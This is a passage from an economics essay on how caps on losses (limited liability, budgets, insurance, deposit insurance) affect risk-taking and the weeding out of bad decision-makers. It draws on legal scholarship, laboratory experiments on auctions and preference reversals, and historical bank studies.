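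Over many periods, the manager again works for a promise of future pay. Investors must reduce the promise after poor results, because otherwise she could divert money and blame bad luck. In one numerical example, she receives cash when the promise is worth more than 56 and gambles when it is worth less than 40. A run of bad luck can therefore lead her to gamble even though the investors are rational and her contract is the best they can offer. Bonuses for surviving a disaster help deter gambling, but if her results are bad enough, she loses eligibility for them and gambles anyway.

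In both models, the agent must have at stake at least her private gain from misbehaving divided by the extra chance of disaster it creates. Biais and colleagues let the principal reduce that gain by shrinking the operation. In the model of DeMarzo and colleagues, the project has a fixed size, so bad results reduce what the manager can lose without reducing what she can gamble with. A principal who shrinks an agent's budget as its stake falls can probably avoid some of this gambling, but will lose some useful work.

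### Creditors who set terms and strangers who cannot

Lenders can protect themselves with similar terms. In the earlier example, lenders who foresaw the owner's gamble demanded 120 for a loan of 80, so she paid for her own protection. Easterbrook and Fischel extend this argument to suppliers, customers and employees, who also deal with a company voluntarily and can ask for better prices or wages if they fear it will not pay. They don't all need to study its accounts, because a union can negotiate for workers and a trustee can watch the company for bondholders.

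Easterbrook and Fischel also treat the survival of limited liability as evidence in its favour. Lenders to small companies often ask the owners for personal guarantees, so contracting around the rule can't be very difficult. Easterbrook and Fischel infer that if large companies and their lenders rarely do so, the rule probably suits both.

This inference barely applies to people who never made a contract. If the owner's company owed 80 to people it had injured, they would bear the same expected loss of 20 as lenders who charged no interest, and they could not have charged for the risk beforehand. A rule can survive because it benefits the people who choose it at others' expense.

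Easterbrook and Fischel accept that this is a real cost but think insurance reduces it. Managers cannot spread their careers over many companies as investors spread their money, so they want their employer to insure against claims that could bankrupt it. The insurer then charges more for riskier activities.

Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, doubt that companies buy enough liability insurance. The insurer Aetna told them that a third of its roughly 350,000 ordinary business policies covered around $300,000 per accident, a third $500,000 and a third $1 million. A tenth of firms had extra cover. Only about 100 claims a year reached the full limit, which might suggest that most victims recover their losses.

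But victims may settle for less because they know the company cannot pay more. In Hansmann and Kraakman's example, a firm with $10 million in assets and $50 million in insurance causes $150 million in damage. The victim has a two-thirds chance of winning in court but could collect at most $60 million, so a trial is worth $40 million. If the insurer offers $45 million, the victim accepts. The settlement is below the policy limit, but the cap has still cost the victim $55 million, because a trial would have been worth $100 million without the cap.

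Limited liability can leave claimants with less than they are owed. *Limited liability and investment* (Hou, 2021) describes the asbestos manufacturer Manville, which filed for bankruptcy in 1982 with more than 16,500 lawsuits pending. None of Manville's shareholders were personally liable. The company set up a fund of over $2 billion for claimants, but the fund's payout rate was 5.1% by the time Hou wrote.

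Hansmann and Kraakman would make shareholders pay for such harm in proportion to their holdings, while keeping limited liability towards lenders and others who can negotiate. They expect this to close some small companies that survive only because their victims bear the cost of their accidents. On this view, limited liability interferes directly with selection by keeping those companies in business.

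Hou argues that a cap on owners' liability can work as a crude subsidy that offsets underinvestment. A company's customers and workers may gain from it in ways that bring its owners no profit, so owners who bear all of its costs may invest too little. Competition weakens this argument because it leaves fewer such benefits outside the company's own profits, and the cap then encourages too much production and too little safety.

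Even Hansmann and Kraakman's proposal would leave a cap in place, because a shareholder who could not pay would go bankrupt. The limit would be the shareholder's own assets instead of the company's.

### Piercing the veil and compulsory insurance

Courts occasionally make shareholders pay a company's debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Easterbrook and Fischel compare it to lightning because it seems rare, severe and unprincipled, but they find some economic sense in the pattern. Almost all the cases involve companies with few shareholders or subsidiaries of other companies. Courts are more willing to pierce the veil for accident victims than for lenders, and when the company had very little capital or misled its creditors. In these cases, the cap on shareholders' losses does less to help investors spread their money and more to encourage risk.

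Fixed rules for piercing the corporate veil encourage evasion. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that if parent companies were liable for the debts of wholly owned subsidiaries, a parent could avoid liability by selling 5% of the shares to someone else. If limited liability were removed for companies with up to 25 shareholders, as has been proposed, risky companies would make sure they had at least 26.

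Governments can instead require insurance. The workshop owner with only $30,000 to lose took too little care against fire because care saved him only $1,500, and he would pay $2,000 to avoid the effort. Suppose he must insure the full $100,000 of possible damage at a premium equal to the expected damage. An insurer that can see how careful he is will charge $10,000 if he is careless and $5,000 if he is careful, so he takes care. An insurer that cannot see this must charge him the same premium either way, which removes even the $1,500 incentive he had before.

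In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) bases a general test on this comparison. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness its cover encourages. Insurers can use deductibles, individual premiums and inspections, or refuse to cover firms that ignore safety standards. Insurance can improve matters most where people would otherwise take far too little care, for instance because they are judgment-proof.

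Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, applies the test to developers of frontier AI systems. He favours compulsory cover for catastrophic risks and a ban on pure captives, insurers that a company sets up to insure itself. Such an insurer would add little outside money and have little independence.

Hansmann and Kraakman object that a government can't easily choose the right amount of insurance for every kind of company, and that the required amount may be far below the damage an accident causes. They see compulsory insurance as a useful supplement to shareholder liability. Their example is hazardous-waste disposal in the United States, where many small companies with little capital operated in the 1970s. A 1976 law required minimum assets or insurance, and a 1980 law extended liability to owners and operators, which courts sometimes took to include parent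 companies, lenders and customers. Afterwards the industry had fewer, larger companies with much more capital. The two reforms came close together, so it is unclear how much compulsory insurance would have achieved alone.

### Where the two kinds of cap converge

When lost capital is replaced automatically, a legal cap and a budget can have much the same effect on selection. Easterbrook and Fischel describe a parent company that puts a risky activity into a subsidiary with little capital. If the subsidiary fails, the parent sets up another with the same managers, so the policy that ruined the first continues. Noe and Smith quote a Gilbert and Sullivan opera in which a bankrupt businessman need only "start another company at once".

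Refills can also turn a budget into a loss-shifting cap inside the firm. Suppose a department manager chooses the purchasing agent, but headquarters pays for the refills without charging the department. For outsiders, the losses stop at the budget, but the manager who could replace the agent doesn't bear them.

A budget can also fail to cap losses if the trader can buy on credit. Suppose the trader with 20 gets another 80 worth of goods from suppliers on credit and puts the whole 100 into the full-sized gamble, which returns 150 or 40. If the firm refuses to pay more than the budget and the suppliers cannot force it to, the firm keeps 70 or nothing, the same results the company's owner faced with 20 of her own money and 80 of debt. If the firm has to honour the debt, it ends with 70 or owes 40, so the budget of 20 has not capped its losses. A budget therefore caps losses only if it covers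 promises to pay as well as payments.

Splitting an activity into small parts also weakens both kinds of cap. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 American case, a taxi hit a pedestrian. As Hou recounts, Carlton held shares in ten companies that owned two taxis each, and the company that owned the taxi in the accident had only the minimum insurance of $10,000. Carlton did not have to pay from his own wealth, and the victim could not collect from the other nine companies.

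Suppose each taxi was worth $10,000 and the accident did $150,000 of damage. A single company with all twenty taxis could have paid in full. The company with two taxis could pay at most $30,000, including the insurance, leaving the victim to bear the other $120,000. If that company failed, its owner would lose only a tenth of the fleet and could go on running the other taxis in the same way.

Easterbrook and Fischel defend the courts' general practice of treating the companies in a group as separate. If courts always combined them, an independent firm with one taxi would have lower costs than a group with twenty, because only the independent firm could limit its liability. Competition would then favour the smallest firms, which tend to carry less insurance, so victims might be no better off.

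A firm can create the same problem for itself by dividing a monthly budget of 100 equally among ten sub-agents. If all of them are exploitable, the firm can still lose 100 a month. But each sub-agent can lose at most 240 in two years, and replacing one costs 240, so a firm that reviews each account separately has no reason to replace even a sub-agent it knows to be bad. If all ten follow the same decision policy and one repair costing 240 would correct them all, reviewing them together could prevent up to 2,400 in losses over those two years.

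## Laboratory experiments on capped losses and exploitable choices

Experimenters can offer people the same gamble twice and change only who pays if it fails. They can also take money from people who make inconsistent choices and see how long those people keep making them. The stakes are small, usually a few euros or dollars, and most subjects are students, but nobody could run such controlled comparisons on real companies.

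### Investing when a cap removes part of the loss

Bosch-Rosa, Gietl and Heinemann (2021) recruited 286 subjects in Berlin for *Risk-Taking under Limited Liability*. In each round, an investor had €8 and could put any share of it into an asset that gained 75% if it succeeded. The asset succeeded if a pattern of 400 red and blue dots had more red dots than blue. The investor saw the pattern for eight seconds, which was too short to count the dots. She then stated how likely success seemed before deciding how much to invest.

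With full liability, the investor lost everything she had invested if the asset failed. With a loss-shifting cap, she lost a quarter of it, and other subjects lost the remaining three-quarters out of their own €8. In one version a single partner bore that loss, and in another a group of loss-takers shared it. A further treatment worked like a loss-stopping cap, in that a failed investment lost only a quarter of its value and nobody else paid.

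An investor with full liability who cares only about her average payoff should invest when she puts the chance of success above 57%. Under any of the caps, she should invest when she puts it above 25%. At a 40% chance, each euro she invests under a cap earns her 15 cents on average, but if a partner bears three-quarters of the loss, the partner loses an average of 45 cents.

The table compares each cap with full liability, in percentage points.

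| Who bears a failed investment | Extra share invested | Rise in stated chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Investor a quarter, one partner the rest | 12.8 | 4.2 |
| Investor a quarter, a group the rest | 10.6 | 2.8 |
| Investor a quarter, no further loss | 10.8 | 0.7 (could be chance) |

The last row comes from later sessions with 54 investors, in which the cap that harmed a partner raised investment by 15.3 points and the stated chance by 4.5. Investors therefore took more risk when failure could hurt someone else, although their own payoffs were the same either way.

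Bosch-Rosa and colleagues explain this by motivated beliefs, which people adjust to suit what they want to do. An investor who gambles with her partner's money can feel better about herself if she believes the gamble will succeed. They estimate that this optimism accounts for about a third of the extra investment, and attribute the rest to the investor's smaller share of the loss. The estimate assumes that the dots affect investment only through the investor's beliefs. In a separate task that supports the explanation, the experimenters told investors the exact chance of success, which left no room for optimism. Investors put in less if a partner could lose than if nobody could.

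The cap had little effect when the outcome was nearly obvious. With 280 red dots, investors put in 89% of their money under full liability and 90% when a partner shared the loss. With 120 red dots, failure was easy to see, and the cap raised investment from 2% to 4%. With 185, the investment also failed, but this was harder to see, and the cap raised the amount invested from 7% to 22%. This fits the difference between gambles and sure losses, since an investor who bears a quarter of an almost certain loss still expects to lose.

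In *Heads We Both Win, Tails Only You Lose*, Ahrens and Bosch-Rosa (2019) had found no change in beliefs. They showed 130 subjects eleven years of prices for unnamed German shares. Subjects estimated the chance that each share would lose value over a two-year period and decided how much of €10 to invest in it. In half of the rounds, 65 of the subjects acted as bankers, who invested a client's €10, kept half of any gain and bore no losses. As bankers, they invested about 33 percentage points more of the €10. Their estimates of the chance of a loss were only 1.1 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be random.

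The bankers could never lose anything, so they had a stronger incentive to gamble than the investors who watched the dots. That probably explains much of the larger increase in their investment. The later experiment, with the dots, was also better suited to finding a small change in beliefs. It showed each investor patterns with the same number of red dots under different rules, whereas each banker had judged one set of shares for himself and a different set for his client.

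The two results on beliefs may not conflict. Ahrens and Bosch-Rosa calculated that if bankers had really been 5 points more optimistic, their experiment would still have produced a result at least as weak as theirs about a third of the time. Their result therefore does not rule out the 3 or 4 points that the later experiment found. Using a new design, *Motivated beliefs, social preferences, and limited liability in financial decision-making* (Ahrens and Bosch-Rosa, 2022) found that among investors with no liability, those who cared more about other people were more optimistic. The evidence that caps increase risk-taking is much stronger than the evidence that they change beliefs.

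The subjects in the dots and shares experiments did not see their results until the end. Their choices show how a cap affects incentives, but not whether losses would have taught them to be more careful.

### Asset markets with capped losses and capped bonuses

In a market, one trader's willingness to gamble also affects the prices that others pay. Baghestanian, Gortner and Massenot ran 20 sessions in Frankfurt with 10 or 12 subjects each for *Compensation Schemes, Liquidity Provision, and Asset Prices*. Half the subjects were investors, who each decided how much of 2,000 units of laboratory money (worth €10) to entrust to a trader. The traders bought and sold a share that paid 0, 8, 28 or 60 units, with equal probability, in each of 15 periods. At the start, the share's expected total payout was therefore 360 units and its maximum was 900.

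Every trader received a fixed wage of 2,000 and, in the basic schemes, half of any gain. If an investor's 2,000 shrank to 1,000, a trader who shared losses lost 500 of his wage, while a trader with limited liability lost nothing. Two other schemes capped the trader's bonus at 300.

When traders shared losses, prices stayed fairly close to the average value of the remaining dividends. Without a share in losses, traders' income depended only on the good outcomes, and prices rose towards the most the share could pay.

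In six of the ten sessions with limited liability, the price in the last period was still close to or above the highest possible dividend. Paying 70 for a share that can pay at most 60 is a sure loss for the investor. A trader whose investor had already lost money would bear none of that loss, so he would have no financial reason to refuse the purchase. The owner whose company was already worth less than its debts was in the same position.

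Investors could have restrained their traders by giving them less money, but they gave about 72 units more per period to traders who had uncapped bonuses and bore no losses than to traders who shared the losses. They also added money after prices rose, and prices tended to rise further when investors added money. Capping the bonuses had no clear effect on prices. Each pay scheme had only five sessions, so the size of these effects is uncertain, but the investors' behaviour is a reason to doubt that a principal who bears the losses will limit them.

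### Money pumps and preference reversals

Since the early 1970s, psychologists have found that many people rank bets differently when choosing between them than when pricing them. For example, a safer bet might offer a 90% chance of winning 10, and a long shot a 30% chance of winning 30, so each is worth 9 on average. A person might choose the safer bet, yet price it at 8 and the long shot at 12. Economists call this a preference reversal.

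An experimenter can turn the reversal into a money pump if the subject has to trade at her own prices. He sells her the long shot for 12, lets her exchange it for the safer bet, which she prefers, and then buys the safer bet back for 8. She has lost 4 and holds neither bet, so he can repeat the same trades.

Lind and Plott (1991) point out in *The Winner's Curse* that an experimenter generally cannot collect money from subjects who lose more than they have been given. Losses in a laboratory money pump are therefore usually capped, and the question is whether the small losses that remain possible are enough to teach subjects to choose consistently.

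Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien tried this in *Preference Reversal and Arbitrage* (1985). Their subjects reversed their preferences about as often as before, but the reversals became smaller. If the person in the example changed her prices to 9 for the safer bet and 9.5 for the long shot, she would still be inconsistent, but each cycle would cost her 0.5 instead of 4. A stake of 100 would keep her in the market for 200 cycles instead of 25, a difference that a count of reversals would not show.

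Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu reported a faster and more complete change in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (1990), where about three money-pump transactions were enough to remove the inconsistency. At 4 per cycle, three cycles would cost the person in the example 12. A cap of 100 is well above that loss, but a cap of 4 would remove her after the first cycle unless somebody refilled her stake.

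In *Rationality Spillovers* (2003), Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren tested whether the lesson carries over to other decisions. Their subjects made choices in one setting where inconsistency cost them money, and hypothetical choices in another. Reversals became less common in both. Subjects mostly became consistent by lowering the price they put on the riskier bets while keeping the same choices between bets.

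Participants therefore applied the lesson beyond the trades that had cost them money, but only to similar decisions. Someone who has learned to price long shots more carefully may still have circular preferences like the fruit buyer's. A laboratory money pump is also unusually easy to notice because the trades come close together and the losses are immediate. A customer would probably learn much less if a seller spread the same trades over several months, among useful purchases.

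Subjects in such experiments also have more reason to learn than the fruit buyer, since they take home whatever they have left.

### Losing money by winning an auction

The winner's curse lies between a bad gamble and a money pump. It arises in common-value auctions, where the item is worth the same to every bidder but nobody knows how much. The person who most overestimates the value is likely to bid the most, so the winner often pays too much. Thaler (1988) describes 48 auctions of jars worth $8 each. Bidders underestimated the value on average, with a mean estimate of $5.13, but the mean winning bid was $10.01, so the winners lost $2.01 on average.

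Casari, Ham and Kagel (2006), in *Selection Bias, Demographic Effects and Ability Effects in Common Value Auction Experiments*, auctioned items worth between $50 and $950 to groups of six. Each bidder received a private estimate that was off by up to $15 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. The highest of six such estimates is $10.71 too high on average, so a bidder who wins with the highest estimate loses money on average unless they bid at least $10.71 below it.

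The table assumes that all six bidders bid the same amount below their estimates, so the bidder with the highest estimate always wins. The last column shows the result for a winner who has only $2 left to lose.

| Bid below own estimate | Wins that lose money | Average result of a win | Average with $2 left to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15.00 | 0% | +$4.29 | +$4.29 |
| $10.71 | 60% | $0.00 | +$0.46 |
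| $5.00 | 91% | −$5.71 | −$1.51 |
| $0.00 | 98% | −$10.71 | −$1.92 |

Someone who bids her estimate loses money in 63 of every 64 wins, so winning with such a bid is close to a sure loss. Risk-neutral bidders who understood the auction would bid about $15 below their estimates. Risk aversion cannot explain bids above the break-even level either, because such bids lose money on average and add risk.

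John Kagel and Dan Levin reported in 1986 that bidders in auctions of this kind systematically paid too much. They gave each bidder some money to lose and removed anyone who lost it all. Robert Hansen and John Lott objected in 1991 that this procedure might have caused the high bids, because a bidder who has lost most of her money has the same reason to gamble as a company owner whose stake has shrunk.

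In Casari and colleagues' auction, capping losses gives bidders little reason to overbid. For a bidder with $2 left, the break-even bid becomes slightly profitable, but bolder bids still lose most of the $2. Outbidding cautious rivals does not help either. If a bidder's five rivals bid $15 below their estimates and she bids $5 below hers, her profitable wins bring her about $0.71 per auction, the same as if she had bid like them. Her other wins cost her $1.67 per auction with full liability, or $0.60 if she has only $2 to lose, so even with the cap she would do better to bid like them.

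Real bidders may not work this out, though, and may be careless when mistakes cost them little. Lind and Plott describe a second way in which the procedure could have misled Kagel and Levin. The people who lose their money may be the ones who have just learned to bid less, so removing them would leave the bidders who have not yet learned.

Lind and Plott tested the objection with groups of seven undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology. They made buyers liable for their losses by having them agree to work off any debt at $10 an hour. Each group also took part in a second auction at the same time, which gave buyers another source of income and made bankruptcy unlikely. Only one subject ended up in debt, and he worked for about an hour to pay off $8.

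The winner's curse still appeared under full liability, although bidders made the mistake less often with experience. In both buyers' experiments, the winner lost money in 8 of the first 10 auctions, and the average result was a loss of about $8. In the remaining auctions, winners lost money in 6 of 17 and made an average profit of $4.57 in one experiment and $3.12 in the other. These profits were about a quarter of what equilibrium bidding would have brought.

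Lind and Plott also ran auctions among sellers. Each seller had an item and could either keep it and receive its value or offer to sell it. The seller who asked the lowest price had to sell at that price. A seller who asked too little received less than the item was worth but still made money, so nobody could go bankrupt. Even so, sellers accepted less than the item's value in 46 of 92 auctions. In the longest experiment, they made this mistake in eight of the last ten auctions, with no sign of learning. But the incentive to learn was tiny, because the average loss there was little more than a cent.

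These results show that the winner's curse can occur without a cap on losses, but not whether a cap makes a difference, because Lind and Plott did not run the same auctions with and without one. *Common value auctions with default*, a doctoral thesis at Purdue University, made that comparison. Subjects bid more aggressively when they could default, and the auctioneer always did better when they could not. Limited liability therefore probably makes the winner's curse worse, even though it is not the basic cause.

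Ngangoué and Schotter (2022), in *The Common-Probability Auction Puzzle*, give another reason to look for the cause of overbidding in how bidders reason. They compared an ordinary common-value auction with a strategically equivalent one in which bidders were uncertain about a probability instead of a value. Subjects bid far too much in the first and close to the equilibrium prediction in the second. Ngangoué and Schotter attribute the difference to how subjects form estimates in the two auctions. A cap on losses is unlikely to explain it unless the cap affected the two auctions differently.

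### Bankruptcy and learning among bidders

Experienced bidders do better on average than beginners. Individuals may have learned, but the average would also rise if the worst bidders went bankrupt and nobody else changed how they bid.

Casari and colleagues designed their experiment to separate selection from learning. Subjects at Ohio State University took part in 30 auctions for money in one session and could return about a week later for 36 more. Anyone whose balance fell to zero or below had to stop bidding, and spare bidders took the empty places.

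In the control treatment, everyone started with $10. In the other two treatments, the experimenters randomly gave each subject $10 or $15, and each active bidder had a 50% chance of receiving another 50 cents after every auction. These random payments kept some subjects in longer than others, so the experimenters could see how people bid when they had more time to learn.

The extra $5 could save a bidder from going bankrupt at her first win. If all six bidders bid their estimates, the winner loses $10 or more about two times in three, which would bankrupt a bidder who started with $10. A bidder who started with $15 would almost always survive, since no estimate is more than $15 too high, and she could then bid less in the next auction.

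The experimenters also varied the reward for returning. In one treatment, subjects received a $20 show-up fee and half their first-session earnings only if they completed the second session. In another, the fee for returning was $5 for half the subjects and $15 for the rest. Without such incentives, people who had done well were more likely to return, so a group of experienced bidders would contain fewer who had done badly.

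Casari and colleagues found that selection had distorted earlier estimates of learning in both directions. Earlier studies had probably underestimated learning within the first session, because bankruptcy removed many poor bidders before they could improve. Women, for example, initially overbid more than men, but those with enough cash did as well as men by the end of the session. These studies had probably overestimated learning between sessions, because much of the apparent improvement came from better bidders being more likely to return.

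Exit therefore left a more prudent group of bidders, as the usual argument about selection predicts, but it also removed some people who would have become prudent if they had stayed. A principal who wants good bidders quickly may prefer a small stake without refill. A principal with few candidates, or one who has already spent a lot on training them, may do better to pay for some early mistakes. Casari and colleagues mention a similar argument for the European Union's procurement rules, which aimed to limit contractors' bankruptcies and help them gain expertise.

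Even in the second session, bidders with below-median college-entrance test scores still bid too much on average. Economics and business students also continued to do worse than others. A refill would have kept all of these bidders in the auctions, whether or not they were learning.

The experiment comes close to directly testing whether caps protect bad policies, but it varied the stake by only a few dollars and lasted two sessions. It also did not compare people who stood to lose their own money with people whose principal would refill their stake. Subjects kept whatever money they did not lose, so even those with more cash had a reason to bid carefully.

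### Random traders who cannot trade at a loss

A principal can also restrict each trade instead of waiting for the agent to learn from its losses or be forced out by them. Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder studied an extreme version of such a restriction in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993). They filled a market with computer programs that made random bids and offers, and compared them with human traders in similar markets.

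Each buyer knew what a unit was worth to it, and each seller knew what a unit would cost it. In one version, the random trading programs could not trade at a loss, so a buyer never bid more than its value and a seller never asked for less than its cost. Together they earned nearly all of the profit available in the market, about as much as the human traders did. Without the rule, they earned less in total.

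The rule works because it blocks every trade that would reduce the group's total profit. If a buyer values a unit at 50 and the seller's cost is 70, no price lets both avoid a loss, so they cannot trade. If the buyer values the unit at 100 and the seller's cost is 40, any allowed trade creates a total gain of 60, and the price only determines how they divide it. One random buyer may pay 99 and another 45 for identical units, so the group can do well while some of its members choose badly.

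A budget gives much weaker protection. A random buyer with a budget of 100 could still pay 70 for something worth 50, and then waste the other 30. Gode and Sunder's rule in effect caps the loss on each trade at zero, so the agent can still make useful purchases after a bad offer. But the rule requires more information than a budget, because somebody has to know what each item is worth.

The rule would not help the fruit buyer if it relied on the buyer's own preferences, which make every swap look profitable. The firm could stop the money pump by assigning every crate the same value, 20. Paying 1 to swap crates would then be a loss, and the rule would block the first swap. In this case, the cap can replace the buyer's prudence because the firm has supplied a consistent set of values.

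In a common-value auction, nobody knows the item's value when bidding, so a rule to prevent losses has to use each bidder's estimate of that value. In Casari and colleagues' auctions, a computer could reject any bid higher than the bidder's estimate minus $15. No bidder could then lose money, and someone who always bid the maximum allowed would bid very close to the equilibrium amount. That bidder would not need to understand the winner's curse, but whoever set the limit would need to know that estimates could be up to $15 too high. If estimates could be $30 too high, bidders who followed the rule could still lose up to $15 on an item.

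## Evidence from banks, firms and traders

Banks, factories and currency traders can lose far more than laboratory bidders, and can do so over many years. Lawmakers have sometimes changed the cap on one group's losses but not on those of a similar group nearby, so economists can compare the two.

The main weakness of these comparisons is that they measure risk and failure but almost never incoherence, so they provide much better evidence about bad gambles than about money pumps. When a bank lends too much to wheat farmers, its managers may be gambling coherently with depositors' money or making incoherent decisions, and the bank's balance sheet looks the same either way.

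A cap on losses might also lead people to take risks they would otherwise have refused, and it might slow the removal of people who choose badly. These effects are easy to confuse, but the first can offset the second, because a bank that takes more risk may fail sooner.

### Bank shareholders who could lose more than their shares

Until the 1930s, shareholders in most American banks had double liability. If the bank failed, someone who owned shares with a face value of $100 could lose the shares and owe up to another $100. Some states gave shareholders ordinary limited liability, also called single liability, and California made them liable without limit for their portion of the bank's debts.

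Double liability would have been just enough to change the choice of the company owner who put in 20 of her own money and borrowed 80. If her gamble failed, she would have to pay another 20 towards the 40 she still owed her lenders.

| Owner's liability | Safe project | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Gamble on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 25 | 70 | 0 | 35 |
| Double | 25 | 70 | −20 | 25 |
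| Unlimited | 25 | 70 | −40 | 15 |

She is now indifferent between the two, and the slightest dislike of risk would make her play safe.

Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021), in *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks during the Great Depression. They matched six single-liability states with neighbouring double-liability states in the same Federal Reserve districts, and kept only banks of similar size. Single-liability banks had a 29% higher rate of distress. If 20 of every 100 double-liability banks got into trouble, about 26 of every 100 single-liability banks would have.

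The neighbouring states might have differed in other ways, so Aldunate and colleagues also looked at nationally regulated banks, whose shareholders had double liability everywhere. If Alabama's state banks had done worse than Georgia's only because the Depression hit Alabama harder, Alabama's national banks should have done worse too. The difference between the liability regimes remained after they adjusted for how national banks did in each state.

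Their measure of distress includes banks that closed permanently, were taken over by other banks, closed temporarily, or raised new capital to replace losses. The last two groups received something like a refill. The effect was strongest among the banks that disappeared. Single-liability banks were 20% more likely to close permanently and 69% more likely to be taken over. The second figure depends on treating every takeover as a failure, which seems reasonable because takeovers in that period commonly involved troubled banks, although some healthy banks probably sold themselves too.

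In this case, the tighter cap on owners' losses seems to have changed how their banks behaved, and more of the banks failed as a result.

Double liability helps separate the effect of incentives from the effect of having more money. A bank with 10 of capital can absorb a loss of 8, but the same loss would bankrupt a bank with 5 of capital and another 5 on call from its shareholders, because the shareholders pay only after the bank has failed. So if double liability prevents failures, it must do so by changing what owners, managers or depositors do beforehand.

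It is less clear which behaviour changed. In 1928, single-liability banks had no more debt relative to their capital, and no less cash, than the others. Aldunate and colleagues suggest that the single-liability banks may have made riskier loans, which would not show up in those figures, or begun to gamble after their first losses. Depositors may also have been quicker to withdraw their money from banks they believed were riskier.

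The second possibility, betting for resurrection, has some support from an earlier period. *The impact of contingent liability on commercial bank risk taking* (Esty, 1998) used data from 1900 to 1915, which Aldunate and colleagues describe as covering 84 publicly traded banks in California, Illinois and Missouri. Banks under stricter liability rules held a smaller proportion of risky assets, and their share and asset values varied less. They were also less likely to add risky assets when their net worth fell. This fits the earlier example, in which a risk-averse owner with limited liability began to gamble once her stake had shrunk.

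Other studies disagree about what happens in a crisis. Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, found that double liability reduced risk-taking but did not guarantee stability when many banks were in trouble. In his state-level data for 1892 to 1930, single-liability states had more bank failures in normal times but fewer in crises, particularly in 1930. By contrast, Aldunate and colleagues report that Goodspeed, studying banks before 1863, found that single-liability banks were more likely to fail in the Panic of 1837. They were less likely to fail in ordinary years, though that difference could be chance.

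Banking crises often hit some regions much harder than others, so in a comparison of whole states a local panic can easily look like an effect of the law. The comparison of neighbours in the Depression handles this problem better than Grossman's data could, but it covers only one crisis, and its states were not a random sample of the country.

### Bankers who married after a change in the law

A cap on a manager's personal losses can matter as much as one on shareholders' losses. In *For Richer, for Poorer*, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) studied bankers in New England between 1867 and 1880, when states were introducing laws that kept a wife's property away from her husband's creditors. A banker who married after such a law could lose only his own wealth, while one who had married earlier could also lose his wife's.

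Suppose two bankers and their wives each have $10,000, and both bankers fail owing $20,000. If creditors can take the first wife's money but not the second's, the first couple loses everything and the second loses half. The second banker therefore has less reason to avoid failure, even if the two men run similar banks in the same town.

A law reduced the liability of bankers who married after it passed. Banks managed by these bankers had more debt relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were largest where the law had reduced the banker's liability most, which makes it less likely that they only reflect other differences between bankers who married before and after the law.

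These banks also took longer to admit their losses. A bank that still counts a bad loan at its full value looks solvent for longer than it is, so its managers can keep lending. The study gives evidence that the banks behaved differently, and at least a sign that imprudent policies were removed more slowly until the depression made the losses hard to hide.

Some of the risk-taking that a cap encourages might have been useful, as Noe and Smith argued about innovation. Koudijs and colleagues checked and found no evidence that the laws increased firms' investment at the county level. Borrowers elsewhere could have benefited, but the study gives no reason to think they did.

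The British evidence agrees with most of the American evidence. *Contingent Capital and Bank Risk-Taking among British Banks before World War I* used data from 1878 to 1912 and found that banks with more contingent liability appear to have taken less risk. Contingent liability is the general term for money that shareholders must pay only if the bank fails.

Mitchener and Richardson (2013), in *Does "Skin in the Game" Reduce Risk Taking?*, found that American banks in states with contingent liability used less debt and made fewer loans for each dollar of capital. Other studies of bank debt found no such effect or the opposite one. Capping owners' losses could in theory raise or lower debt, because owners with less to lose want to borrow more, but lenders who expect them to gamble charge them higher interest.

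Monitoring by depositors also complicates the comparison. Depositors at a double-liability bank can expect to recover some money from its shareholders if it fails, so they have less reason to watch what it does. Raising the cap on owners' losses could in principle make a bank more reckless if the weaker monitoring outweighed the owners' added caution.

Aldunate and colleagues discuss two studies, one of the Panic of 1893 and the other of the Depression, that found larger withdrawals from banks with less shareholder liability. The researchers took this as a sign that depositors were watching these banks more closely. Aldunate and colleagues observed similar withdrawals but think the banks were in worse condition, which would explain why more of them failed. Both explanations could be true, since depositors who watch a bank closely will leave when its condition worsens.

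American states abolished double liability soon after 1933. Many shareholders resented having just paid for bank failures they had not caused, when they were already short of money. Aldunate and colleagues cite Macey and Miller's argument that the decision was political and made banking less safe. If that is right, the survival of single liability is poor evidence that it was the better rule.

### Depositors with nothing to lose

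Deposit insurance caps the losses of a bank's depositors, not its owners. It weakens one of the pressures that remove badly run banks, because insured depositors have little reason to avoid them.

Suppose a careful bank pays 3% interest and a reckless one pays 4%, but the reckless bank has a 2% chance each year of failing and repaying nothing. An uninsured depositor would gain 1.9% on average at the reckless bank, so she chooses the careful one. With full insurance, she gets 4% from the reckless bank even if it fails, so the reckless bank can grow by attracting the careful bank's customers.

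Eight American states passed deposit insurance laws between 1907 and 1917. The laws covered banks with state charters, but the Supreme Court ruled that national banks could not join. Calomiris and Jaremski (2019), in *Stealing Deposits*, used this division to compare insured and uninsured banks in the same states, and compared both with banks in neighbouring states without insurance.

In the states that adopted deposit insurance early, deposits in state banks rose by 31% relative to deposits in national banks between 1907 and 1912, compared with 2% in the comparison states. Nebraska and South Dakota passed insurance laws in 1909 that took effect later, and deposits in their state banks did not rise unusually until the insurance funds began operating. This timing makes it unlikely that whatever led the states to pass the laws was also drawing money into their state banks.

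Insured banks lent out a larger share of their assets, held less cash, and kept their capital close to the legal minimum. Calomiris and Jaremski found that depositors considered an uninsured bank's soundness when deciding whether to trust it, but seemingly ignored soundness when the bank was insured.

Crop prices almost doubled between 1914 and 1919 because the First World War reduced supplies from elsewhere. Total bank deposits grew by 139% in the early insurance states and by 90% in the comparison states. Within the insured system, most of the new money went to counties where the price rise mattered most, and banks lent much of it out. When crop prices fell in the early 1920s, the insured systems collapsed, and many depositors lost money because the insurance funds could not pay.

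The cap on depositors' losses therefore affected selection as well as behaviour. During the boom, insured banks that took more risk gained deposits from uninsured banks nearby, so competition rewarded taking bad risks. These banks eventually failed, but only after they had grown and made many more bad loans.

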